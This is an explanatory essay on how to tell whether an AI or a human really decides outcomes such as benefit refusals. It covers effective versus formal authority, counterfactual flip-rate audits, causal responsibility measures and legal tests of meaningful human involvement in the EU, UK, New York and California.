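# Verifying whether an AI actually makes the decisions it is credited with

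## What it means to say that an AI made a decision

Banks, insurers, employers and government agencies use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a medical payment, a job interview or a benefit. They also tell customers, courts and regulators who made those decisions, and they can be wrong. They may credit an AI with decisions that people make. For example, Albania's government announced that Diella, an AI with the title of minister, would award all public tenders (Reuters, 2025), but the prime minister has since said that people will still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Organisations may also credit people with decisions that an AI makes. Former employees of the US health insurer Cigna told ProPublica that its doctors signed refusals in batches after an algorithm had picked out the claims. Cigna disputes this account.

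To check either sort of statement, we need some idea of what making a decision involves. It includes several jobs, which different people and machines can do.

### The chain behind a decision

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claims to settle. For each claim, an AI advises "grant" or "refuse" and an official signs the decision, so on paper all 1,000 decisions are human. Advice means whatever the AI puts forward before the outcome is final, which in another office might be a score or a draft letter. The official is the reviewer, the person who can accept or change the advice before it takes effect.

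Before the official opened the first file, somebody had chosen which claims would go through the AI and which answers it could return. If the only answers are "grant" and "refuse", no claimant gets a part payment or a letter asking for a missing payslip, even though no official rejected those outcomes. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the formal sign-off.

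Somebody also set the criteria the AI applies. A benefits law may refer to need, but a program works with something like an income limit or a predicted probability of fraud. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes how such systems turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, so that authority is often exercised before any final decision. The people who choose these measures are often not the ones who sign the decisions. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) observed that in some large public agencies the officials who used to deal with individual clients had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

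If the office buys its AI from a vendor, it hands judgement to a system for which an outside company has already set some criteria and limits in training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". The office can reword its instructions to the model, but it cannot retrain it. To test how much these limits constrain a model, Park put 20 two-option scenarios to commercial models and to versions of Meta's Llama from before and after alignment training, in which a developer tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After that training, Llama was substantially less able to switch its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. The evidence for the commercial models is indirect, because outsiders have no versions from before this training to compare them with.

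The claimant, an employer or a tax register may then supply the data, and the AI computes its advice from them. The official reviews the advice, and a clerk or a payment system carries out the result. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided this later part of the chain into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. The benefits office has automated most of the analysis and perhaps the payment. The AI and the official share the selection, and how they share it depends on the office's rules as much as on the software. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two ways of handling identical recommendations. In one, staff can question a recommendation and a manager decides whether to adopt it. In the other, the recommendation is the default, and employees must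 justify departing from it.

Suppose the office wrongly refuses a claim. The vendor's engineers had set the income limit slightly too low, an employer had reported a month's pay twice, the AI returned "refuse", the official signed, and the payment system closed the file. The engineers decided how much income is too much. The AI decided that this claimant was over the limit, based on the employer's figures. The official decided to let the refusal stand, if she considered the matter at all.

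The people who write an AI system's software can fairly be said to decide its general policy, but that leaves individual cases undecided. The engineers choose a rule, or a way of learning one, without seeing the cases it will later be applied to. If the model learned its criteria from past cases, they may be unable to predict what it will return for the next one.

### Formal and effective authority

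Most disputes about whether an AI made a decision concern the steps between its advice and the formal approval. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real (or effective) authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board they hardly control, top executives may sway the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up.

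Their model explains why this happens without anyone breaking a rule. A superior and a subordinate have to pick one of several projects, and at first neither knows what any of them is worth. The superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by working harder. If the superior finds out, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she rightly approves it. Some of the projects are disasters and she cannot tell which, while his favourite is worth on average a fraction α of what her own best choice would bring, which is better than nothing. The subordinate therefore controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although he has no right to decide.

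Anything that lowers *E* shifts control to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole discuss urgent decisions and superiors with too many subordinates. They also mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no interest in it until it was finished.

In this comparison, the official is the superior and the AI is the subordinate. An official with a heavy caseload who first sees each claim when the advice appears on her screen is in much the same position as the late juror. She may reverse any refusal, but she has no basis for choosing which one. The comparison is imperfect, and the AI case looks worse where the two differ. A human subordinate puts more effort into finding good projects when he expects to get his way, so the superior gains something from losing control. Aghion and Tirole even show that, for this reason, the best arrangement keeps her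 somewhat overloaded. An AI's output does not get worse when officials keep overruling it, so overloading them saves staff time but brings the office no other benefit.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts an earlier model to examine how an AI affects human effort. In one version, the human holds the right to decide and follows the AI's recommendation when she finds no answer herself. The AI finds an answer with probability *E*, and its choice is worth a fraction β of what her own preferred choice would be worth to her. Her gain from finding the answer herself is therefore proportional to 1 − *E*β, which shrinks as the AI improves. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, 1 − *E*β is also the probability that she finds it. If β is 0.8 and the AI finds an answer half the time, she finds one herself in 60% of cases and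 follows the AI's recommendation in 20%. If the AI finds an answer 90% of the time, those shares change to 28% and about 65%, even though she still holds the right to decide.

These results are theoretical, with no data from real offices, and both models assume that a person who knows better will act on it. Real reviewers may let advice through even when they suspect it is wrong and have the power to change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that operators may be afraid to override a system that later proves right, or may feel unqualified to contradict it.

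The EDPS concludes that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is effectively automated. Its example is a risk-scoring tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the tool's rating. This suggests that they deferred to the tool because it was automated, but doesn't prove it, because officers who studied every suspect and found the tool reliable would also have followed it frequently. "Rubber-stamping" should refer only to approving advice without considering whether it is right, in which case the approval does not affect the outcome.

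Two benefits offices could thus hold identical files, each with 1,000 pieces of advice, 1,000 signatures and no disagreements, even though officials in the first office worked through each claim and found the AI correct, while those in the second signed whatever came up. Only giving both offices the opposite advice on the same claims would reveal the difference. The first office would mostly have reached the same outcomes, while the second office's outcomes would have changed with the advice. The flip rate measures this effect. Saying that the AI made the second office's decisions means that its advice caused the outcomes in this way. It implies nothing about whether an AI has intentions, or whether it can hold authority as a human office-holder does, which *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* treats as a separate matter.

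### Why misattribution pays

Some wrong attributions are honest mistakes. The EDPS notes that an organisation that installs an advisory system may believe nothing is automated as long as a person takes the last step. But wrong attributions can also bring money, legal convenience and a better reputation.

Naming a person as the decision-maker can satisfy a legal duty with little effort. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that many of them treat human oversight as what makes a government's use of an algorithm permissible. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain instances, but only if high-impact decisions get meaningful human review. Private companies face similar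 rules. ProPublica reported that many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. A quick signature takes far less work than a review and looks the same in the file.

The person who signs a decision can also be blamed for it. Green argues that nominal oversight makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate while vendors and agencies shift accountability for its errors to low-level operators. His argument relies on his finding that the great majority of research shows people to be unreliable overseers of algorithms. Holding reviewers responsible seems reasonable when they have the time and knowledge to catch errors.

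Governments and companies also have reasons to credit the machine. Green notes that governments adopt algorithms partly to replace biased human decisions with "objective" ones. A politician suspected of favouritism has good reason to say that a computer chose; Albania's prime minister promised that with Diella, tenders would be "100% free of corruption". A company can hope to win customers and investors by selling a service as autonomous while hidden staff do the work, since software is cheaper to expand than a workforce. An agency may even credit both the machine and the human, praising its algorithm's objectivity when it asks for the budget and pointing to the official's signature when a claimant appeals.

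### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the term to a person who had little control over an automated system but bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. Unlike the car's crumple zone, this arrangement protects the technology's reputation while the nearest human operator takes the blame, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

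Her clearest example comes from aviation. US regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft, which gives the pilot formal authority. But on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer sits between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces, and in normal operation it overrides manoeuvres that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. A 1986 press report on the first of these airliners, the A320, quoted an expert who expected it to protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot". In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, a later Airbus model. The autopilot and the protections stopped working, and the crew had to fly by hand while alarms sounded. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer discarded the reading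 and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports led with the pilots' loss of control.

Elish acknowledges that operators in such cases may have made mistakes. She accepts that control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shut off pumps that had started automatically and would have helped cool the reactor. They did so because their instruments were misleading. They had to infer one critical water level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full during the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error.

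The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press coverage attributed them to a computer malfunction. Elish suggests that the technicians were not blamed because they could not tell that the machine had failed, apart from patients' reports of pain, and because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Her evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and mainly American press coverage, so it cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. It does suggest that timing matters. In the benefits office the official's name is on all 1,000 decisions, and if a batch of refusals proves wrong, an investigator will find that name long before anyone examines the income limit, the employer's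 figures or the number of minutes the office allowed for each claim.

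## How to measure who determined an outcome

Two officials in one office can differ in the same way as the two benefits offices. Suppose Ruth and Sam each settle 1,000 claims, and in both batches the AI advises refusing 500 and granting 500. Each official agrees with the AI in 95% of cases (the follow rate) and disagrees in 5% (the override rate). Ruth reads every file and would have made the same decisions without the AI. Sam accepts whatever the AI advises, except when he occasionally clicks the wrong button. Their totals are still identical, since each refused 475 of the claims marked "refuse" and 25 of the claims marked "grant".

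In a counterfactual audit, an auditor changes one input to a decision, here the AI's advice, and checks whether the outcome changes. Ruth refuses the same 500 of her 1,000 claims whether the AI marks them all "refuse" or all "grant". Sam refuses 950 when the advice is "refuse" and 50 when it is "grant". Officials remember files, so a real audit would usually assign the advice at random instead of running the same batch twice.

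The flip rate is p1 − p0, where p1 is the probability of refusal when the AI advises refusal, and p0 is the probability of refusal when the AI advises granting the same claims. Sam's flip rate is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and Ruth's is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

The figures 0.95 and 0.05 also appear in Ruth's ordinary records, since she refused 95% of the claims marked "refuse" and 5% of those marked "grant". In her case they don't measure the advice's influence, because the facts of each claim drive both the advice and her decision. Statisticians call this confounding. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who prefers one of two treatments for sicker patients. Comparing the two groups' outcomes would be misleading even if the treatments worked equally well.

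The result also depends on what the auditor compares the advice with. Suppose Sam is competent and would have reached Ruth's answers without the AI. Removing the AI would then change at most a tenth of his outcomes, and the office could truthfully say that the AI makes little difference. But while the AI is there, Sam's competence doesn't affect the outcomes, and he would accept 95% of any wrong advice. Switching the advice is therefore a better test of who decided than removing the AI.

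A flip rate can also change as officials get used to a system, because they may come to trust it too much or stop paying attention to its alerts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

### From the flip rate to one claimant

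The flip rate is the share of claimants whose outcome follows the AI's advice minus the share whose outcome goes against it. The rest would get the same refusal or grant whatever the AI advised. A few outcomes may go against the advice, for instance because an official who distrusts the AI looks harder at the claims it recommends granting. So a flip rate of 0.90 does not mean that exactly 90% of Sam's claimants owed their outcome to the advice.

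An audit that measures only p1 and p0 cannot separate these two shares, but it can give a range for each. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the share whose outcome follows the advice lies between max(0, p1 − p0) and min(p1, 1 − p0), and that no narrower range is possible without more data or assumptions. For Sam, the range is 90% to 95%. If nobody's outcome goes against the advice, the share is exactly p1 − p0.

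Ruth's range is much wider, from 0 to 50%. Her flip rate would also be zero if she followed the advice for half her claimants and did the opposite for the other half. Combining the audit with her ordinary records rules this out. When the AI marks every claim "grant", Ruth grants 500. In her ordinary work, she granted 475 of the claims marked "grant", so only 25 of the claims marked "refuse" would have been granted under the opposite advice. Ruth refused 475 claims marked "refuse", so at most 25 of these refusals, about 5%, can have depended on the advice. The same arithmetic for Sam gives at least 450 out of 475, or about 95%. Both results assume that the officials behave in the audit as they do in ordinary work.

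Sam's claimants could use this figure in court, but most cases will be less clear. Suppose the auditor assigns advice at random to another official's claims and finds p1 = 0.6 and p0 = 0.4. The share of claimants whose outcome follows the advice is then between 20% and 60%. For one claimant who was refused after the AI advised it, Tian and Pearl's formula divides these limits by p1, so the probability that her refusal depended on the advice is between one third and 1. That range is too wide for a civil court to decide whether the refusal more probably than not depended on the advice. If the advice more than doubled the risk of refusal, the lower limit would exceed one half and the court could conclude that it did. As Dawid and Musio point out, a smaller increase does not prove that the refusal probably didn't depend on the advice.

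More data of the same kind would not help, because nobody can observe the same claimant both with and without the advice. Dawid and Musio illustrate the problem with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court was willing to consider the first claim only for the highest dose, and it found that the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish the second. Similarly, a claimant may be able to prove that advice sways an official but not that it swayed him in her case.

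Details about the case can narrow the range. If Sam reads the files of self-employed people and signs the rest without reading them, an employed claimant should use the flip rate for employed claimants, which will be higher than Sam's average.

### Changing the reviewer

The matching test for the human keeps the claims and the advice the same and changes the reviewer. If the outcomes differ, the reviewer influences them.

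Comparing Ruth with no reviewer at all, so that the office carries out the AI's advice automatically, is more informative than comparing her with an equally careful colleague. Swapping in the colleague may change nothing, because both follow the facts. But when the AI gives its ordinary advice, even the comparison with no reviewer doesn't distinguish Ruth from Sam. Removing either would change 50 outcomes in 1,000, which is just their override rate. The difference appears when the auditor fixes the advice at values that a careful reader would often reject. If every claim is marked "refuse", the office refuses all 1,000 with no reviewer, 950 with Sam and 500 with Ruth.

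The two tests can show that an outcome depended fully on both the AI and the official, or on neither, so their results are not shares of a fixed total. Suppose the office refuses a claim only if the AI advises refusal and the official independently agrees. If both decide against a claimant, changing either decision would have prevented the refusal, so the outcome depended fully on each. Now suppose that either of them can refuse a claim alone, and both do. Changing just one decision makes no difference, so it looks as if neither caused the refusal.

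### Backups and standby supervisors

Under the "but-for" test, a simple form of counterfactual dependence used in law, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a backup would have produced B anyway. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle without hers, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it was the cause.

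A supervisor can be a backup of this kind. Suppose she has decided that a certain claimant will get nothing, and she will refuse the claim herself if the AI advises granting it. The AI advises refusal, so she does nothing. The flip rate for this claim is zero because switching the advice would not have changed the outcome, even though the AI's advice produced the refusal. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases with this structure to argue that people can be morally responsible for an act even if someone standing by would have prevented them from doing anything else.

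The Halpern-Pearl account, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, repairs the but-for test. In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- The outcome would have been different if the event had been different and some set of other facts had stayed as they actually were.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

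In the supervisor's case, we hold fixed the fact that she did not step in. Advice to grant the claim would then have led to a grant, so the AI's advice caused the refusal. When the AI and an official can each refuse a claim alone and both do, the two refusals together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The supervisor did not cause the refusal, but she had effective authority over it because she would have blocked any other outcome. The flip rate of zero therefore correctly indicates who controlled the outcome but is misleading about what produced it. An auditor should find out both, and may also want to check whether a standby supervisor would actually step in. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a supervisor can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise that something is wrong and has enough causal influence to act on it.

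The results of the Halpern-Pearl account depend on how completely the events are described. If the description of the rock-throwing mentions two throws and a broken bottle, but not whose rock hit, the account can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's as the cause. An auditor has the same difficulty if they know the advice and the outcome, but not whether the supervisor stepped in.

Sam's click is a but-for cause of every refusal he signs, because the claimant would have got her money if he had clicked "grant" instead of "refuse". Halpern proves that every but-for cause is also a cause under his definition. The awkward result is that an office can correctly say a human act caused each refusal. This is why the matching test replaces the reviewer and not just the click.

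*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of what is normal to an earlier definition of causation, because that definition did not always match people's intuitions. It is unclear how this would affect whether Sam's signature counts as a cause. An override is unusual for him, which makes his signature look less like a cause, but the rules presumably expect him to read the file, which makes it look more like one.

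### Influence through training and selection

Suppose the vendor trained the AI on Ruth's past decisions, and it now predicts her answers so well that she stops reading. Her flip rate rises to Sam's level, and replacing her while keeping the advice fixed makes almost no difference. Yet the outcomes are mostly the ones she would have chosen, because her influence now comes through the training data. To measure that influence, an auditor would have to retrain the AI on another official's decisions and compare the advice. Ruth has shaped the general policy, much as engineers do when they write a rule, while the AI settles the individual claims. If she changes her mind, it will keep applying her old views. If the AI instead asked for her current wishes about each claim and drafted its advice to fit, changing her wishes would change the outcome, and the AI's role would be closer to a clerk's.

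An AI can also influence outcomes without giving advice on them. Suppose an AI picks 200 of 1,000 claims for an investigator to read, and the office pays the other 800 automatically. The investigator studies all 200 files and refuses 60. Her decisions look entirely human because she has no advice to follow. But the office would have paid those 60 claimants if the AI had not picked their files, and no person considered the other 800 claims.

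Here the auditor should switch the selection by sending files to the investigator at random. If she refuses 10% of them, p1 is 0.1. The office never refuses a claim she doesn't see, so p0 is 0. The upper and lower bounds are then both 10%, so one claimant in ten would be refused if picked and paid otherwise. Each of these refusals also depends on the investigator, who could have approved the claim.

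### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, which is a drawback when many people and systems contribute to an outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before the outcome depended on any one vote, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has responsibility 1.

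If the benefits office lets two officials and the AI settle appeals by majority vote, a 3–0 refusal gives each member responsibility 1/2, because one other vote would have to change before that member's vote could change the outcome. A 2–1 refusal gives responsibility 1 to each of the two members who voted to refuse and 0 to the dissenter. These numbers need not add up to 1, so they are not percentage shares of the decision.

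This calculation assumes the three vote independently. If both officials copy the AI, switching its vote would switch all three. The AI's responsibility for a 3–0 refusal is then 1, while each official's is still 1/2. The tally is the same in both cases, so an auditor has to know who would have followed whom.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But the measure concerns only causes. Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what she knew before acting. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman who fires it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an official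 may be highly responsible for a refusal but hardly to blame if she could not have known that the AI's income limit was wrong. A court might instead ask what she should have known.

### The human share of the information

The degree of responsibility describes one known set of events. Someone designing or auditing a system may want to know how much the human contributes on average. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with information theory. When the human has the last word, her share is

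Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X)

where X is her action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of her actions, −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which measures how uncertain they are. It is 1 bit if she refuses half the claims and 0 if she always does the same thing. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's output is known. A share of 0 means that the output completely determines her action, and a share of 1 means that the two are statistically independent.

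Ruth refuses half her claims, so H(X) is 1 bit. She departs from the advice 5% of the time, so knowing it leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, and her share is 29%. Sam's share is also 29%, because the formula uses only the pattern of advice and decisions, which is the same for both of them. The measure shows how much of the outcome the AI's output fails to predict, but not whether an official who agrees with the AI was following it.

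Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an idealised human who knows the system's sensitivity, meaning how well it tells two kinds of case apart, and combines its output with her own evidence in the best possible way. If the system shares her priorities and is more than twice as sensitive as she is, her share falls below 20%, even though she can overrule it every time. Her share rises if the system's priorities differ greatly from hers, because its advice is then less useful to her.

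In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether real people behave like this. They gave 60 students a simulated quality-control job. Each student saw rectangles of varying length and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a system's verdict. The task was harder for half the students, and every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and one that was right 87% of the time.

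| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 students did the harder task with two accurate systems. With the one that shared their priorities, the measured human share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other raised so many false alarms that only about half its red lights were right. The students relied on it much less, and their share was 85%, against a predicted 73%. Across all six conditions, the predicted and measured shares correlated at 0.98. So the model predicts well where the human share will be higher or lower, but its figure for the share can be off by more than 30 percentage points.

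The largest gap supports the objection that a person can add information to a decision, and so score well on this measure, yet still make the decision worse. Students with the harder task overestimated their own ability and gave the accurate system too little weight. Students and system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to follow the system. A high share shows that a person affected the outcomes but does not show that she exercised any judgement, since an official who decided every claim by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%.

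Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, respond in part by separating the two questions for single past events, to which the average measure does not apply. One number measures the human's share of the information behind the decision, and another measures how reasonable her action was. In their example, a system's alarm alone implies a 72% chance of a real problem, while the operator's own observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, and 79% of the information comes from her. She dismisses the alarm, and the problem turns out to be real. Her decision still gets the top score for reasonableness because it was the best choice on the evidence she had. To calculate either number for an official in the benefits office, an investigator would need to know what the official had seen in the file before signing, which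 the signature does not show.

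## How the law tells a human decision from an automated one

Courts and regulators usually have to classify a decision after the event, when nobody can change the advice to see whether the decision changes. Data protection law therefore tests whether a person took a genuine part in the decision before it took effect, rather than relying on a flip rate. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this approach to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. The EU adopted a general version in 1995, and other jurisdictions have since written their own tests.

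### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a benefit or loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

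In guidelines of 2017, the EU's data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any process with a person in it, including Sam's. Under the guidelines, a token review does not count as human involvement, so an organisation has to look at what its reviewer does.

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a credit score and the final lending decision came from different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender turned down an applicant after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency to explain. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but did not reveal the weights it gave each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

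The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise get no explanation of the score. The agency would not owe them one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. That finding shows only how often banks follow the score. The Court did not set a percentage or a test for distinguishing a bank that investigates every applicant from one that copies the score.

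National authorities have applied Article 22 to credit scoring since then. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), Austria's regulator found automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. The proposal was still pending in August 2026.

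### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

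The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM), titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO expects a reviewer to assess the decision while it can still change, and to have the authority and discretion to change it. The reviewer also needs enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and has to take the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision about every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated.

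Under the draft, the people who design a system do not count as involved in its decisions, because they finish their work long before anyone applies. But the ICO treats simple rules differently. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its terminal rejects the others, the shop made the decision and the terminal only applied it. If a lettings platform's software assesses a tenant's history and behaviour and blocks the lease, the software made a decision. On this view, even if no official opened a file in either case, the rules on automated decisions might not apply at all to a benefits office that turned away everyone above a fixed income, but they would apply to one that relied on a predicted risk of fraud.

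The ICO appears not to have finalised its guidance on AI and automated decisions. The consultation had a closing date of 29 May (ICO, 2026), and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), dated 13 November, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on the subject. Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, expected the code before the end of the year.

### Thresholds in New York and California

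New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools and to tell candidates about the tools. The law applies only if a tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, an output meets this test if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion someone reached by other means.

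California's privacy regulator took a different approach in its rules on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator dropped that wording in 2025.

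So New York asks how much the score weighs, while California, like the EU and the UK, asks what the person did. Three recruiters who use the same AI in different ways show how far these questions diverge:

| How the recruiter uses the AI's score | EU and UK | New York City | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects every low scorer without reading the application | Automated | Covered | Covered |
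| Reads and weighs every application, but gives the score more weight than anything else | Human | Covered | Not covered |
| Adds the score to four other test marks of equal weight and rejects everyone below a total, without reading further | Automated | Probably not covered | Covered |

Many recruiters never write down the weights that New York's test relies on, and outsiders cannot see them, so the test is harder to apply than its use of numbers suggests. An employer that publishes no bias audit may be breaking the law, or it may have concluded that its tool falls below the threshold. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had examined 32 companies and found one breach. State auditors found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

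### One process, two kinds of decision

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published the results of its work with more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, a number from A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026). Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told the regulator that hiring managers reviewed the candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and then selected people for the next stage by hand. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the results, concludes from the evidence that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions. The regulator often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom.

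The ICO gives the example of a hiring tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can open everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classifies the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject each candidate.

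Suppose there are 300 candidates, of whom 60 are green, 90 amber and 150 red, and the manager properly considers all the green candidates and 30 of the amber ones. She has then made 90 human decisions. The 150 red rejections are automated, and if she rejects the other 60 amber candidates without considering them, those rejections are automated too under the ICO's criteria. The company's files record all 300 decisions as clicks by one manager. An auditor who sampled only the people she shortlisted would find careful review in every case, so a sample has to include rejected candidates, preferably those with the lowest scores.

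The classification also omits some of the AI's influence. A green candidate gets a human decision in the legal sense, but only because of her score, just as the benefits investigator read only the files that the AI had picked.

Employers can fix the problem by having someone consider every candidate. In the ICO's example, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, along with other material such as CVs, before deciding whom to reject. The study covers a few dozen employers and gives no figure for how many of their decisions were automated. It cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

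### Judgments that turned on what people had done

The fullest court examination of a claimed human review comes from the Netherlands. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspected fraud, that specialist staff then investigated under internal protocols, and that it closed an account only if two of them agreed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as showing "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

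In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for three of the drivers. *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced these particular decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to the AI Incident Database, the staff worked from an office in Kraków, and Uber had not made their qualifications clear. The court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", a phrase also quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023).

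The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Nobody disputed the interview, and the court found it plausible enough that a person had actually intervened. An interview is good evidence that staff could learn something that was not in the software's data, but weaker evidence that they would have acted on it, since a company can interview a driver whose account it will close whatever he says.

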